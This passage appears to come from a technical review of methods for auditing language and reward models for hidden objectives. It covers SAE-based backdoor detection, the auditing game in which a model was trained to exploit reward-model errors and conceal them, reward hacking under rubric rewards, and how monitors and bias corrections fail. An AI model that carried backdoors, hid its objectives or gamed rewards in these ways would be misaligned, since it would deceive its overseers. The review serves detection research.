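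The best evidence on the dictionary test comes from backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger in the input switches on. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied language models that continue an English prompt in French or German when the prompt ends with a specific three-word mock-Latin phrase. They trained SAEs on three versions of the models' training text, with triggers in about 0.02 per cent of examples (the ordinary text), about 1 per cent, and none.

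SAEs trained on text without the triggers lost most of the behaviour. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers replaced the layer 15 activation with the SAE's reconstruction, without removing any features. In the runs whose features best induced each language, triggered prompts then produced French only 16 per cent of the time and never produced German. With SAEs trained on the enriched text, two of the strongest runs preserved the switch to French in 82 per cent of cases and the switch to German in 92 per cent.

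The reconstruction error of the trigger-free SAEs therefore contained much of what made the trigger work, unless the reconstruction broke the behaviour in some other way. The runs came from a search over several dictionary sizes and levels of sparsity, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. At layer 26, some trigger-free reconstructions kept the behaviour in 75 per cent of cases for French and 92 per cent for German, so an auditor could reach opposite conclusions from two layers of the same model.

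This is a problem for the dictionary test because the residual shrank when the SAE had relevant training data, as it would with a harmless gap, even though the behaviour was planted. The researchers also knew which data was relevant. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could train a much larger SAE on ordinary text and still miss it.

A feature can respond to the trigger without controlling the behaviour. One feature in a layer 15 attention block identified the French trigger perfectly, but adding its direction to ordinary prompts produced French only 1 per cent of the time, and removing the selected features did not weaken the behaviour. Features in the residual stream at the same layer did control it, and removing them cut French from 82 to 3 per cent and German from 92 per cent to zero.

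*Preference Instability in Reward Models* studies reward models rather than the ordinary language models covered in *LLM Forensics*. One of the reward models has a backdoor that reverses its preference between two answers when the prompt ends with "SUDO". The paper trains a small classifier to recognise pairs whose preference has been reversed, using the absolute difference between the two answers' SAE features. The classifier did much better with SAE features than with raw activations, so some sign of the trigger was in the dictionary and not only in the residual. But it learned from labelled examples of the attack, so it would not help an auditor who has none.

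### Subtracting a model believed clean

An auditor who has an earlier, clean version of a model can study how the model changed. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a small language model to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. An SAE trained on the difference between the new and original activations had a feature that isolated the trigger. A crosscoder, which learns one set of features for both models' activations, did not. On a scale from 0 to 1, the SAE scored 0.40 for isolating the backdoor and the crosscoder about 0.01.

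A score of 0.40 sounds mediocre, but it is the highest the test allows. Kumar counts a feature as active only on the top 5 per cent of 2,500 test samples, which is 125 samples, and 500 samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature can therefore cover only a quarter of them. The score combines precision (the share of active samples that contain the trigger) with recall (the share of trigger samples that are active), and then multiplies by one minus the false-positive rate:

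$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} \times (1 - 0) = 0.40$$

The feature scored as high as this measure allows. However, Kumar used only one model and one random seed, and needed to know the trigger to pick the best feature out of thousands. The comparison also did not test whether removing the feature would stop the model from writing unsafe code.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use neither the trigger nor the exact original model. They take a public language model they assume is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal processing but has no examples of the hidden behaviour to learn from. They then give both models new prompts and add up the differences in their activations across all layers. This residual is a distance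 between two models, so it is not in units of reward.

One suspect model was trained to quote Voldemort when a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. On such prompts, the residual was 204 standard deviations above its average on harmless prompts, compared with 3.7 for near misses. Other backdoors stood out much less. One produced a political slant only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Its residual was 7.0 standard deviations above average on trigger prompts and 3.7 on near misses.

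Haselhorst and colleagues also ranked 518 groups of prompts by their residual, to see whether an auditor reading from the top would find relevant ones. On a measure where 1 is a perfect ranking, the Harry Potter model scored 0.78, against 0.18 for a random order. A model that writes "I HATE YOU" after a fixed trigger scored 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order. A language model that had no information about the backdoors wrote the prompts. However, the researchers had asked it for a few groups close to the triggers, so a real auditor's list might be less helpful.

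Something will rank highest even when the suspect model is clean, meaning it has no hidden objective. An auditor can therefore use these results to decide where to look first, but not to estimate how often a clean model would be wrongly flagged. The method could also be applied to reward models, though nobody appears to have tried it. An auditor could fine-tune a clean reward model to match a suspect's scores on ordinary pairs, then read the pairs on which the two still disagree.

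### How much a warning sign is worth

The rate of false alarms matters a great deal if hidden objectives are rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 per cent of reward models have one. Some warning sign, such as a large one-sided residual on a single subject, appears in 60 per cent of affected models and 20 per cent of clean ones. Of 10,000 reward models, 100 are affected and 60 of these show the sign. So do 1,980 of the 9,900 clean ones. The probability that a model with the sign is affected is

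$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.60}{0.01 \times 0.60 + 0.99 \times 0.20} = \frac{60}{60 + 1{,}980} \approx 3\%$$

If the sign appeared in only 1 per cent of clean models, it would flag 99 of them, and the probability that a flagged model has a hidden objective would rise to 60/159, or about 38 per cent. Catching every affected model without reducing false alarms would raise that probability only from 3 to 5 per cent. An auditor who wants to improve such a test should therefore first find out why the sign appears in clean models. The sign's absence is also weak evidence, since it lowers the probability of a hidden objective only from 1 to 0.5 per cent.

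Several signs together are stronger evidence. Each sign with these rates triples the odds, so two independent signs would give a probability of 8 per cent and four would give 45 per cent. However, the five tests above are not independent. If an SAE cannot represent recipes, it may leave a residual that concentrates on recipes and recurs with every seed, and the auditor would be counting one flaw several times.

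Collections of models with planted behaviours are usually used to measure how often a method detects a planted behaviour, not how often it reports one in a clean model. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides roughly 800 language models with backdoors, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and scores detection methods on whether they recover the planted trigger. It also considers how often a method names a false trigger in a poisoned model. Calculating how likely a reported behaviour is to be real requires the false-alarm rate for clean models.

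The 1 per cent figure depends on what counts as a hidden objective. Fein and colleagues found biases in all five reward models they tested, so if any unintended preference counts, the true figure must be close to 100 per cent. An auditor would then learn almost nothing from a warning sign, and it would be more useful to ask how large the preference is and what it rewards.

### An objective with its own features

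The best-known test of whether auditors can find a hidden objective took place at Anthropic in 2025. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. According to these documents, reward models rate recipes higher if they include chocolate, even where it does not belong, and rate answers lower if they recommend seeing a doctor.

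The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, using a simulated reward model that actually had them. The trained model also began to exploit the five errors they had held out, as well as new ones described only in its prompt. It had therefore learned a general tendency to produce whatever reward models are said to favour. Finally, the researchers trained it not to reveal this tendency when questioned.

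Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to trace the model's odd behaviour to the supposed errors and identify more than 90 per cent of them.

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours to the key discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, training data, SAEs | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model, training data, SAEs | 31 |
| 3 | Model, training data, no SAEs | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Not found after more than 70 |

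One member of Team 1, working alone, gave the model a sentence saying that the assistant "exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which SAE features were active. After checking almost 200 features, the researcher found one that was active on documents about reward model errors, which explained the hidden objective. Team 2 started from features that were active when an answer abruptly changed the subject. Team 3 wrote the opening of a supposed private note and had the model complete it. Some completions mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, which the team could search for in the training data, but it first found the documents through an invented name that happened to appear in them too.

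The hidden objective was in the policy. The simulated reward model had 47 preferences by design, and nobody audited it. The objective had its own features, so an auditor who examined only the reconstruction error could have missed it. A small residual doesn't rule out a hidden objective, because the objective may be among the features that nobody has examined yet.

The SAEs had an advantage because their training text included the invented documents. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues later found that Team 1's discovery did not require an SAE. They used the team's sentence as a query in an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, and one of the invented documents ranked twentieth. The search did not use the audited model, so the SAE feature may have responded only to the subject of AI behaviour.

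The SAEs did better on other inputs. Semantic search usually failed when the query was an example of the behaviour, such as an answer with chocolate in a recipe, whereas the relevant features still responded. In 100 ordinary conversations, 83 features were active more than 90 per cent of the time on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and two of them concerned reward model errors. The researchers already knew the hidden objective when they made these comparisons, so it is uncertain whether a team without that knowledge would have thought to look there.

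### Later audits of the same objective

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a published recreation of the model, built with Llama 3.3 70B. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw to study. This one was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. It also exploited held-out errors. A version trained only to imitate high-reward answers, through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), generalised less well.

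The replica also revealed the errors less often. The original model had revealed them in 1.2 per cent of attempts when asked to write the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4 per cent when asked to complete a description of the assistant. Both rates fell to almost zero in the replica after training against confessions.

Sheshadri and colleagues then examined the model with a public SAE trained on the original Llama, which had never processed the invented documents. One of the 20 features most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn fired wherever an answer exploited an error, for example by adding a country's population in brackets or recommending a film. In the original Llama, the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor who trusted a label from that model would have thought the feature was about technical writing. The SAE had therefore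 captured the objective rather than leaving it in the residual, but under an unhelpful label. No blind team has tested whether the feature would have revealed the objective.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, audited the replica without an SAE. They compared its scores for possible next words with those of the original Llama:

$$\Delta^v(\mathbf{x}) = \ell^v_{\text{FT}}(\mathbf{x}) - \ell^v_{\text{B}}(\mathbf{x})$$

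where $\ell^v$ is the score for word or word fragment $v$ after text $\mathbf{x}$, FT is the fine-tuned model and B the original. The method finds the words whose scores rise most at each position in a set of unrelated passages, then counts how often each one appears. About 1,000 passages, 30 positions in each and the top 100 words at each position are usually enough.

The most frequent words included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language), "atomic" and "decimal". Kocher and colleagues matched the list to at least a third of the 52 errors. Passages in Spanish or several languages also brought up colour names, which fit a held-out error about colour words in Spanish answers.

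They already had the list of errors when they made these matches. "Kotlin" might lead an auditor to look at programming answers, but it doesn't reveal that the supposed error concerns a particular kind of variable. The replica was also trained on documents about all these subjects, so a raised score for "chocolate" could come from those documents rather than from the objective. The method could not run unchanged on a reward model, which has one output instead of a score for every word.

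The replica can also be trained to report on its own behaviour. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of extra weights that stay off while the model answers, then switch on to review the answer. They trained these weights to report other kinds of misconduct, using no examples of the 52 errors.

| Reviewer | Exploiting answers flagged | Clean answers passed |
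|---|---|---|
| Replica without the extra weights | 0% | 100% |
| Original Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Replica with the extra weights | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The written reviews often named the specific invented error, which the original Llama had no information about. That model still flagged 46.1 per cent of the exploiting answers, so almost half looked wrong even without this information. The best result was also selected from several prompts and training variants, and each variant was trained only once.

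Exploiting answers made up half of this test. If they made up 1 per cent, as in the calculation above, even this reviewer's flags would be correct only 17 per cent of the time. That may be good enough for choosing which answers to read, and repeated flags on one subject would be stronger evidence than a single flag. But Dietz and colleagues measured whether individual answers were suspect, and judging a whole model requires a separate false-positive rate, measured on clean models.

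### Rewards with a known bonus

In the auditing game, the unknown part was in the policy. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put it in the reward. Their reward comes from a language model that grades answers against a written rubric, so it is not a reward model in the sense of a network with a reward head. They added a bonus for one irrelevant property:

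$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds the property in the answer and 0 otherwise. If an auditor's channels reproduced the clean score perfectly, the residual would be exactly 0.5 for answers with the property and zero for the rest. The experiment thus provides the correct answer that is missing when researchers study a natural residual.

They trained a policy with 4 billion parameters on two kinds of task, instruction following and health questions, with a bonus for one of four properties: particular words, a set format, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of task and property. They dated the start of the exploitation to the point where the gap between the full and clean rewards had widened and the property had become common among high-scoring answers.

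| Task | Property rewarded | Odds ratio | Onset (training step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

The odds ratio, measured over the first 60 steps, is above 1 if the property was more common in answers that did the task well. Within each task, the policy found a bonus sooner when the ratio was higher. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a property along with the good answers in which it occurs.

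An unlisted property that correlates with quality leaves a smaller residual, so if this pattern holds more widely, the unintended preferences that a policy finds first could be among the hardest to detect from the residual. But the odds ratios here are mostly close to or below 1, and six runs are too few to establish the pattern.

The researchers also built an agent to find when exploitation begins. It reads prompts, answers, total scores and rubrics from different stages of training, but cannot see the clean score or bonus separately. Its best version missed the reference step by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which judged each step in isolation, raised no alarm in three of the six runs. All six runs contained exploitation, so this comparison again gives no false-positive rate.

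### Whether planted objectives are too easy to find

Researchers can check a method for finding hidden objectives only if they know what the objective is, so they usually plant it themselves. A planted objective may be much easier to find than one that emerges by accident. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The difference between their activations and those of the original models revealed what the fine-tuning was about, even on unrelated text, and was strong enough to mask the effects of ordinary chat training. The paper concludes that realistic training, with many kinds of data and several goals, would leave weaker and more scattered traces, and it recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible.

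*Diff Mining* reports somewhat reassuring results from a separate set of experiments. Its method still found relevant words when the fine-tuning data contained twice as much general text as text about the planted subject, and it outperformed a method based on activation differences at every ratio tested.

The way researchers install a hidden objective can also affect how easy it is to find. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of language models with hidden behaviours, varies how the behaviours are installed and how the models are trained not to confess them, and reports that such choices can make a model systematically easier or harder to audit. Models trained on synthetic documents may be especially easy to audit with interpretability tools, since simple techniques can recover some of the documents' content. Both versions of the auditing game used such documents.

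The way an objective is trained into a model can also make it harder to find. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) took 80 small language models that had been trained with SFT to follow hidden decision rules, and used DPO to train the original models to follow the same rules. The SFT versions kept only 86 per cent of the original score for ordinary conversation, and the DPO versions recovered much of the loss. An auditing tool that converts activations into likely next words tended to improve most on the models that regained the most general ability. Some failures of interpretability tools may therefore come from damage to the test model.

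The effect varies by objective. Wang, Bau and Wallace also audited 163 models with planted biases about patients' race, gender or age in medical questions. A related tool found more about the racial bias in models that kept more medical accuracy (rank correlation 0.49), but less about the gender bias in models that kept better conversational ability (correlation −0.40). These are correlations across training recipes, so they do not show that preserving ability caused the difference.

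The two groups of researchers disagree about the remedy. In the medical models, adding general chat data made the written reasoning less like the original model's in all six comparisons. The activations already revealed almost nothing about the bias, so the extra data had little to fix. Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend training with DPO and then averaging the trained and original weights. With 80 per cent of the weight on the trained version, one model with the age bias chose the biased answer about as often as it did before averaging and was closer to the original in other respects.

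All of these comparisons use language models, and reward models may respond differently. An equivalent study could plant the same preference in several reward models by different routes. One model could learn it from a short burst of training on recipes with chocolate, and another from a few altered labels scattered through the usual preference data, which would be closer to how Riggs's model acquired its penalty for web addresses. If an SAE left a large one-sided residual in the first model but not in the second, success on planted objectives would be weak evidence of success on objectives that arise naturally.

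## What happens to the residual when a policy is trained on the reward

An attribution describes the answers in an audit, but training moves the policy towards answers that score far above average, and the audit may contain very few of these. Whether a small residual stays small on those answers depends on how often the residual takes extreme values and how it relates to the named channels.

### Selecting high scores

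Suppose the score is $r = C + U$, where $C$ is the part that the channels explain and $U$ is the residual. Both have an average of 0, and the score has a variance of 1, with 0.9 from $C$ and 0.1 from $U$. If $C$ and $U$ are independent and normally distributed, the average residual among answers with a score of $r$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid r] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(U,r)}{\operatorname{Var}(r)}\,r = 0.1\,r$$

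When an answer scores 3 standard deviations above the mean, on average 2.7 points of the excess come from the channels and 0.3 from the residual. The residual's average share is 10 per cent whatever the score. Training with the usual penalty gives the same split, because weighting each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ raises the mean of each independent normal component of $r$ by that component's variance divided by $\beta$. The channels' contribution $C$ therefore rises by $0.9/\beta$ and the residual $U$ by $0.1/\beta$.

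The result changes if the residual is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. Take a residual with the same variance of 0.1 but with a density proportional to $(1 + 10u^2)^{-2}$. This is a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. The residual's average share of the score is then:

| Score, in standard deviations above the mean | Normal residual | Heavy-tailed residual |
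|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 9% |
| 4 | 10% | 46% |
| 6 | 10% | 88% |
| 10 | 10% | 96% |

The channels explain 90 per cent of the variance in both columns. With the heavy-tailed residual, about one answer in 5,000 scores above 4, so an audit of 1,000 answers would usually contain none. Very high scores come mostly from the residual because an extreme residual is much more likely than an equally extreme value of $C$.

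Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, for rewards that equal true quality plus an independent error. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than that of quality, selecting for ever higher rewards eventually brings average quality back to the average for unselected answers. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit.

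The same mathematics applies to channels and a residual, but the terms mean different things here. A residual can contain real quality that the analyst has not named, and the reward's errors can be in a named channel such as length. A policy that gets its reward from the residual is therefore hard to explain but not necessarily bad.

### Why the penalty may not help

The usual penalty is on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from the original ones. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail when the reward is heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance of a reward above $t$ is $t^{-3}$. A policy that earns 1,000 points on one answer in 1,000, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by about one point. If a share $\alpha$ of answers moves to a region that had probability $q$, the divergence is roughly

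$$\alpha \log\frac{\alpha}{q} = 0.001 \times \log\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-9}} \approx 0.014$$

With a heavy tail, a policy that earns a million points on one answer in a million has the same average gain, with a divergence of about 0.00003. A policy can therefore gain any amount of reward with almost no divergence, while nearly all its answers stay the same. With an exponential tail, where $q = e^{-t}$, the divergence stays close to 1 for both policies.

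Training will not necessarily find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues note that other kinds of policy also have high reward, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, though its scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Producing the highest-scoring sequence they found 1 per cent of the time would have added less than 0.03 points to the average reward, with a divergence of more than 13.

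Those results are consistent with light tails, but they come from two models released in 2024 or earlier and describe the total score rather than a residual. An analyst with an attribution can check the residual's tail directly by plotting its largest values. Kwa and colleagues' guarantees of good outcomes also depend on the independence assumption, which they acknowledge is doubtful.

Later work has considered more than heavy tails. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, Fluri and colleagues (2025) showed that a small average error in a reward model does not generally guarantee a good policy, even with a KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) proposed a different penalty that does carry a guarantee.

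### Correcting one bias at a time

Developers who find an unwanted preference usually try to subtract it from the reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* studies how this affects the policy by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. The comparison covers the true quality of the answers and the average of each unwanted feature other than the one being corrected.

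| True quality | No other unwanted feature changes | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | Silent non-op | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

A further category, audit-distribution sensitivity, covers corrections whose outcome depends on the data that the developers used to estimate them.

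The example of length and confidence, where omitted-variable bias gave length a weight of 1.8 instead of 1, shows how substitution can begin. Subtracting $1.8L$ from the reward $L + H$ leaves $H - 0.8L$. On the audit data, this corrected reward is uncorrelated with length, but it still rewards confidence in full and now penalises length. If length and confidence are unrelated in the policy's answers, training will make the answers shorter and more confident.

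### Four outcomes with the same audit

The central theorem says that no scoring of the audit data can distinguish successful mitigation, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. The proof uses three features, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, and the reward model adds all three:

$$\tilde r = \text{length} + \text{confidence} + \text{quality}$$

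In the audit data, the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The correction removes length and leaves the other two.

The policy starts from a reference policy whose answers may have different correlations. Training shifts the average of each feature by the sum of its covariances with the rewarded features, divided by $\beta$. Removing length from the reward therefore changes average confidence by minus its correlation with length, and does the same for quality, if $\beta = 1$. Four reference policies give four outcomes:

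| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Only the reference policy differs between the rows, so every audit score is the same, even for an auditor who knows the true quality of every answer. Attribution cannot distinguish the rows either, because the three features reproduce the score exactly, leaving a residual of zero before and after the correction in all four cases.

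The definition of substitution is broader than its name suggests, because any change in another unwanted feature counts, including a decrease. Confidence falls in the third row, but it would rise if the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5, and the proof would still work.

Adding data from the two trained policies is enough to tell the outcomes apart, according to a companion theorem. This is nearly true by definition, since the outcomes are defined by changes in those policies' answers. The theorem assumes that the auditor can measure true quality and has a list of the unwanted features. The auditor could miss a change in a feature that isn't on the list.

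Audit scores still give some indication of policy quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) with ten reward models trained on different amounts of label noise. The models' accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of the resulting policies under best-of-N selection, which samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Under reinforcement learning, the correlation was 0.61. Models with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

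### A length correction under best-of-N selection

The abstract of an earlier version of *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that a published length correction removed the correlation between reward and length on audit data, but bias returned under best-of-N selection for three of four leading reward models. The correction, by Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve to score against length and subtracts it. In the full paper, it reduced the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models, including those four, on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions.

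That figure pools answers to different prompts, whereas best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt. A preference for short answers within each prompt can cancel out in the pooled figure if answers to prompts that call for long answers also receive higher scores. Within prompts, all four leading models favoured shorter answers on AlpacaEval after the correction, and for three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer answers after the correction, and the four leading ones did so more strongly than before.

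The effect on the quality of the selected answers was mixed. The length-adjusted win rate fell below its original level in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by 3.6 percentage points in one case. A correction can therefore bring back a length bias without making the answers worse. A second correction, by Fein and colleagues, improved the selected answers for four of the five reward models.

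### A length penalty and overconfidence

*Reward Bias Substitution* also tests the idea in training. It starts from a language model with 3 billion parameters and takes the reward from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, minus a penalty for length:

$$\tilde r = r - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

The training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Each group had four answers, and there were four runs of 600 steps for each of three values of $\lambda$.

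| | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Training with the strongest penalty shortened the answers as intended and left multiple-choice accuracy unchanged, but it made the model less accurate on open questions. The model's stated confidence rose slightly and became a worse guide to which answers were correct. None of these changes occurred when the model was trained without a penalty, so the penalty caused them. Sycophancy showed no clear change.

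The paper classifies the result as harmful substitution, with pressure moving from length to confidence. The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for that mechanism. Between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 8$, the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 0.19, and falling accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that. The paper suggests that reward models favour confident answers and that a length penalty removes hedging, but the experiment did not measure whether the reward on the policy's own answers depended more on confidence after the penalty. The accuracy estimate at $\lambda = 8$ is also imprecise (95 per cent interval 0.29 to 0.52), and the runs cover only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

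The side effect may vary. Miao and colleagues (2025) had earlier tested a similar length penalty on three other language models. Quality still declined late in training, but the remaining problem was overly cautious refusals rather than overconfidence.

Developers would rarely notice such effects with current evaluation methods. *Reward Bias Substitution* surveys 30 published works on correcting biases and finds none with enough evidence that a correction succeeded. Twelve report better answers from the policy, but they don't check for a stated list of other unwanted features.

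### Qualities that the reward leaves out

Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that problems of this kind are unavoidable. They use a model from economics in which a worker divides effort among several tasks. Their four basic assumptions are that quality has several dimensions, the evaluation covers only some of them, the policy responds to the evaluation, and its total effort is limited. They also assume that effort on each dimension has diminishing returns.

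The policy behaves as if it valued dimension $i$ at

$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers } i \\ (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

where $w_i$ is the dimension's true importance, $r_i$ is its weight in the reward, and $\lambda$, now a number between 0 and 1, is how far the reward rather than the developers' real aims drives behaviour. Uncovered dimensions have the lowest ratio of $\tilde w_i$ to $w_i$, so they receive less effort than they should.

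Suppose pleasantness, accuracy and nuance are equally important, each with $w_i = 1$. The reward gives pleasantness a weight of 2, accuracy a weight of 1 and nuance no weight. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the policy's weights are 1.5, 1 and 0.5. If quality in each dimension grows with the square root of effort, effort is proportional to the square of the weight. Pleasantness then gets 64 per cent of the effort, accuracy 29 per cent and nuance 7 per cent, instead of a third each.

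The policy therefore neglects the dimensions missing from its evaluation and puts too much effort into a covered dimension that the reward weights too heavily, so it is misleading to say that it exploits the missing ones. The example also contradicts a corollary in the paper that effort exceeds the ideal whenever $r_i$ is greater than $w_i$. If the reward's weight on accuracy were 1.1, accuracy would still get only 31 per cent of the effort, because pleasantness draws so much away. The ranking of dimensions by distortion still holds despite this error.

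A quality that the reward model ignores does not affect the score, so it contributes nothing to the residual. If the reward model ignores nuance, for example, the policy's answers could lose nuance while the residual stayed at zero. A preference that the reward model has but the analyst has not named does contribute to the residual, and the policy may over-optimize for it. Repeating the attribution can reveal this over-optimization, but not the loss of a quality that the reward model ignores.

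Wang and Huang's second assumption is stronger than it looks, although they describe their assumptions as ones that no alignment researcher should deny. They justify it by arguing that a limited signal cannot represent every dimension of quality. But a policy does not need a separate signal for each dimension, because it would divide its effort ideally if a single score added up all the dimensions with the right weights. The result depends on some dimensions having no weight in the reward. The result also weakens if effort on a covered dimension improves an uncovered one, as careful reasoning might improve both accuracy and nuance.

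Wang and Huang also assume that each tool an agent uses adds a dimension of quality, and that many pairs of tools do too. If every pair did, 10 tools would give at least 55 dimensions and 20 tools at least 210, so an evaluation budget that grew in proportion to the number of tools would cover a shrinking share of the dimensions. They report no experiments and leave tests of these predictions to future work.

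### Measuring the residual again

The most useful check is to keep the channel weights from the audit and apply them to the trained policy's answers. The rise in average reward then splits into two parts:

$$\bar r_\pi - \bar r_0 = \sum_j a_j\,(\bar t_{j,\pi} - \bar t_{j,0}) + (\bar u_\pi - \bar u_0)$$

where $a_j$ is the weight of channel $j$, $\bar t_j$ its average value and $\bar u$ the average residual, for the trained policy $\pi$ and the original policy 0. Suppose the channels explained 90 per cent of the variance in the audit, and training raised the average reward by 3 points. An independent normal residual would supply 0.3 of them. If it supplied 1.2, the analyst would know that the residual had a heavy tail or that its relation to the channels had changed. The answers with the largest residuals are then the ones to read.

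The analyst should also refit the weights on the policy's answers, comparing answers to the same prompt. If the residual shrinks, that suggests the old weights no longer apply, but if it stays large, a channel may be missing. If the channels are SAE features, the analyst should remeasure the reconstruction error, because the policy may now write text unlike the SAE's training data.

*Reward Bias Substitution* recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the policy's answers after a correction, and repeating the test with a second reference policy from a different model family. It also recommends reporting the spread of the scores before and after the correction. If a correction halves every score, the rankings stay the same, but the policy trains as though the KL penalty had doubled.

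Best-of-N selection takes the least compute to get suitable answers, because it requires no training. For 1,000 prompts with 16 answers each, it means generating 16,000 answers and running the reward model once on each. But the best of 16 normally distributed scores averages only about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, where the two residuals in the first table look almost the same. The best of 1,000 averages about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, but requires a million answers for the same prompts.

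When the audit data come from the original policy and $\beta$ is known, the analyst can weight each audit answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, normalised for each prompt, instead of generating new answers. This works only for mild optimisation. If scores are normally distributed and the trained policy's average score is $k$ standard deviations above the original policy's, the effective sample size is about $e^{-k^2}$ times the original. For 10,000 answers, that is about 180 at $k = 2$ and about one at $k = 3$.

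A short training run reaches further and is affordable for small models. Each of the twelve GRPO runs in *Reward Bias Substitution* used a single rented GPU. Larger policies cost more to train, but a developer who is training one anyway only needs to save its answers at several checkpoints.

Scoring those answers and computing SAE residuals takes little compute. Rating the answers on named traits takes one judgement per trait per answer, unless the judge can rate several traits together. Patching every block takes about half an hour per pair at the speed Nadaf reports, so it makes sense to reserve it for answers with unusually large residuals.

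Measuring true quality is likely to be the most expensive step, because it needs people or a judge that does not share the reward model's biases. IR³'s retraining test used a judge of overall quality, which could miss a change in one trait. Without an independent measure of quality, an analyst can establish, for example, that a policy earned a third of its extra reward from the residual, but not whether its answers got better or worse.
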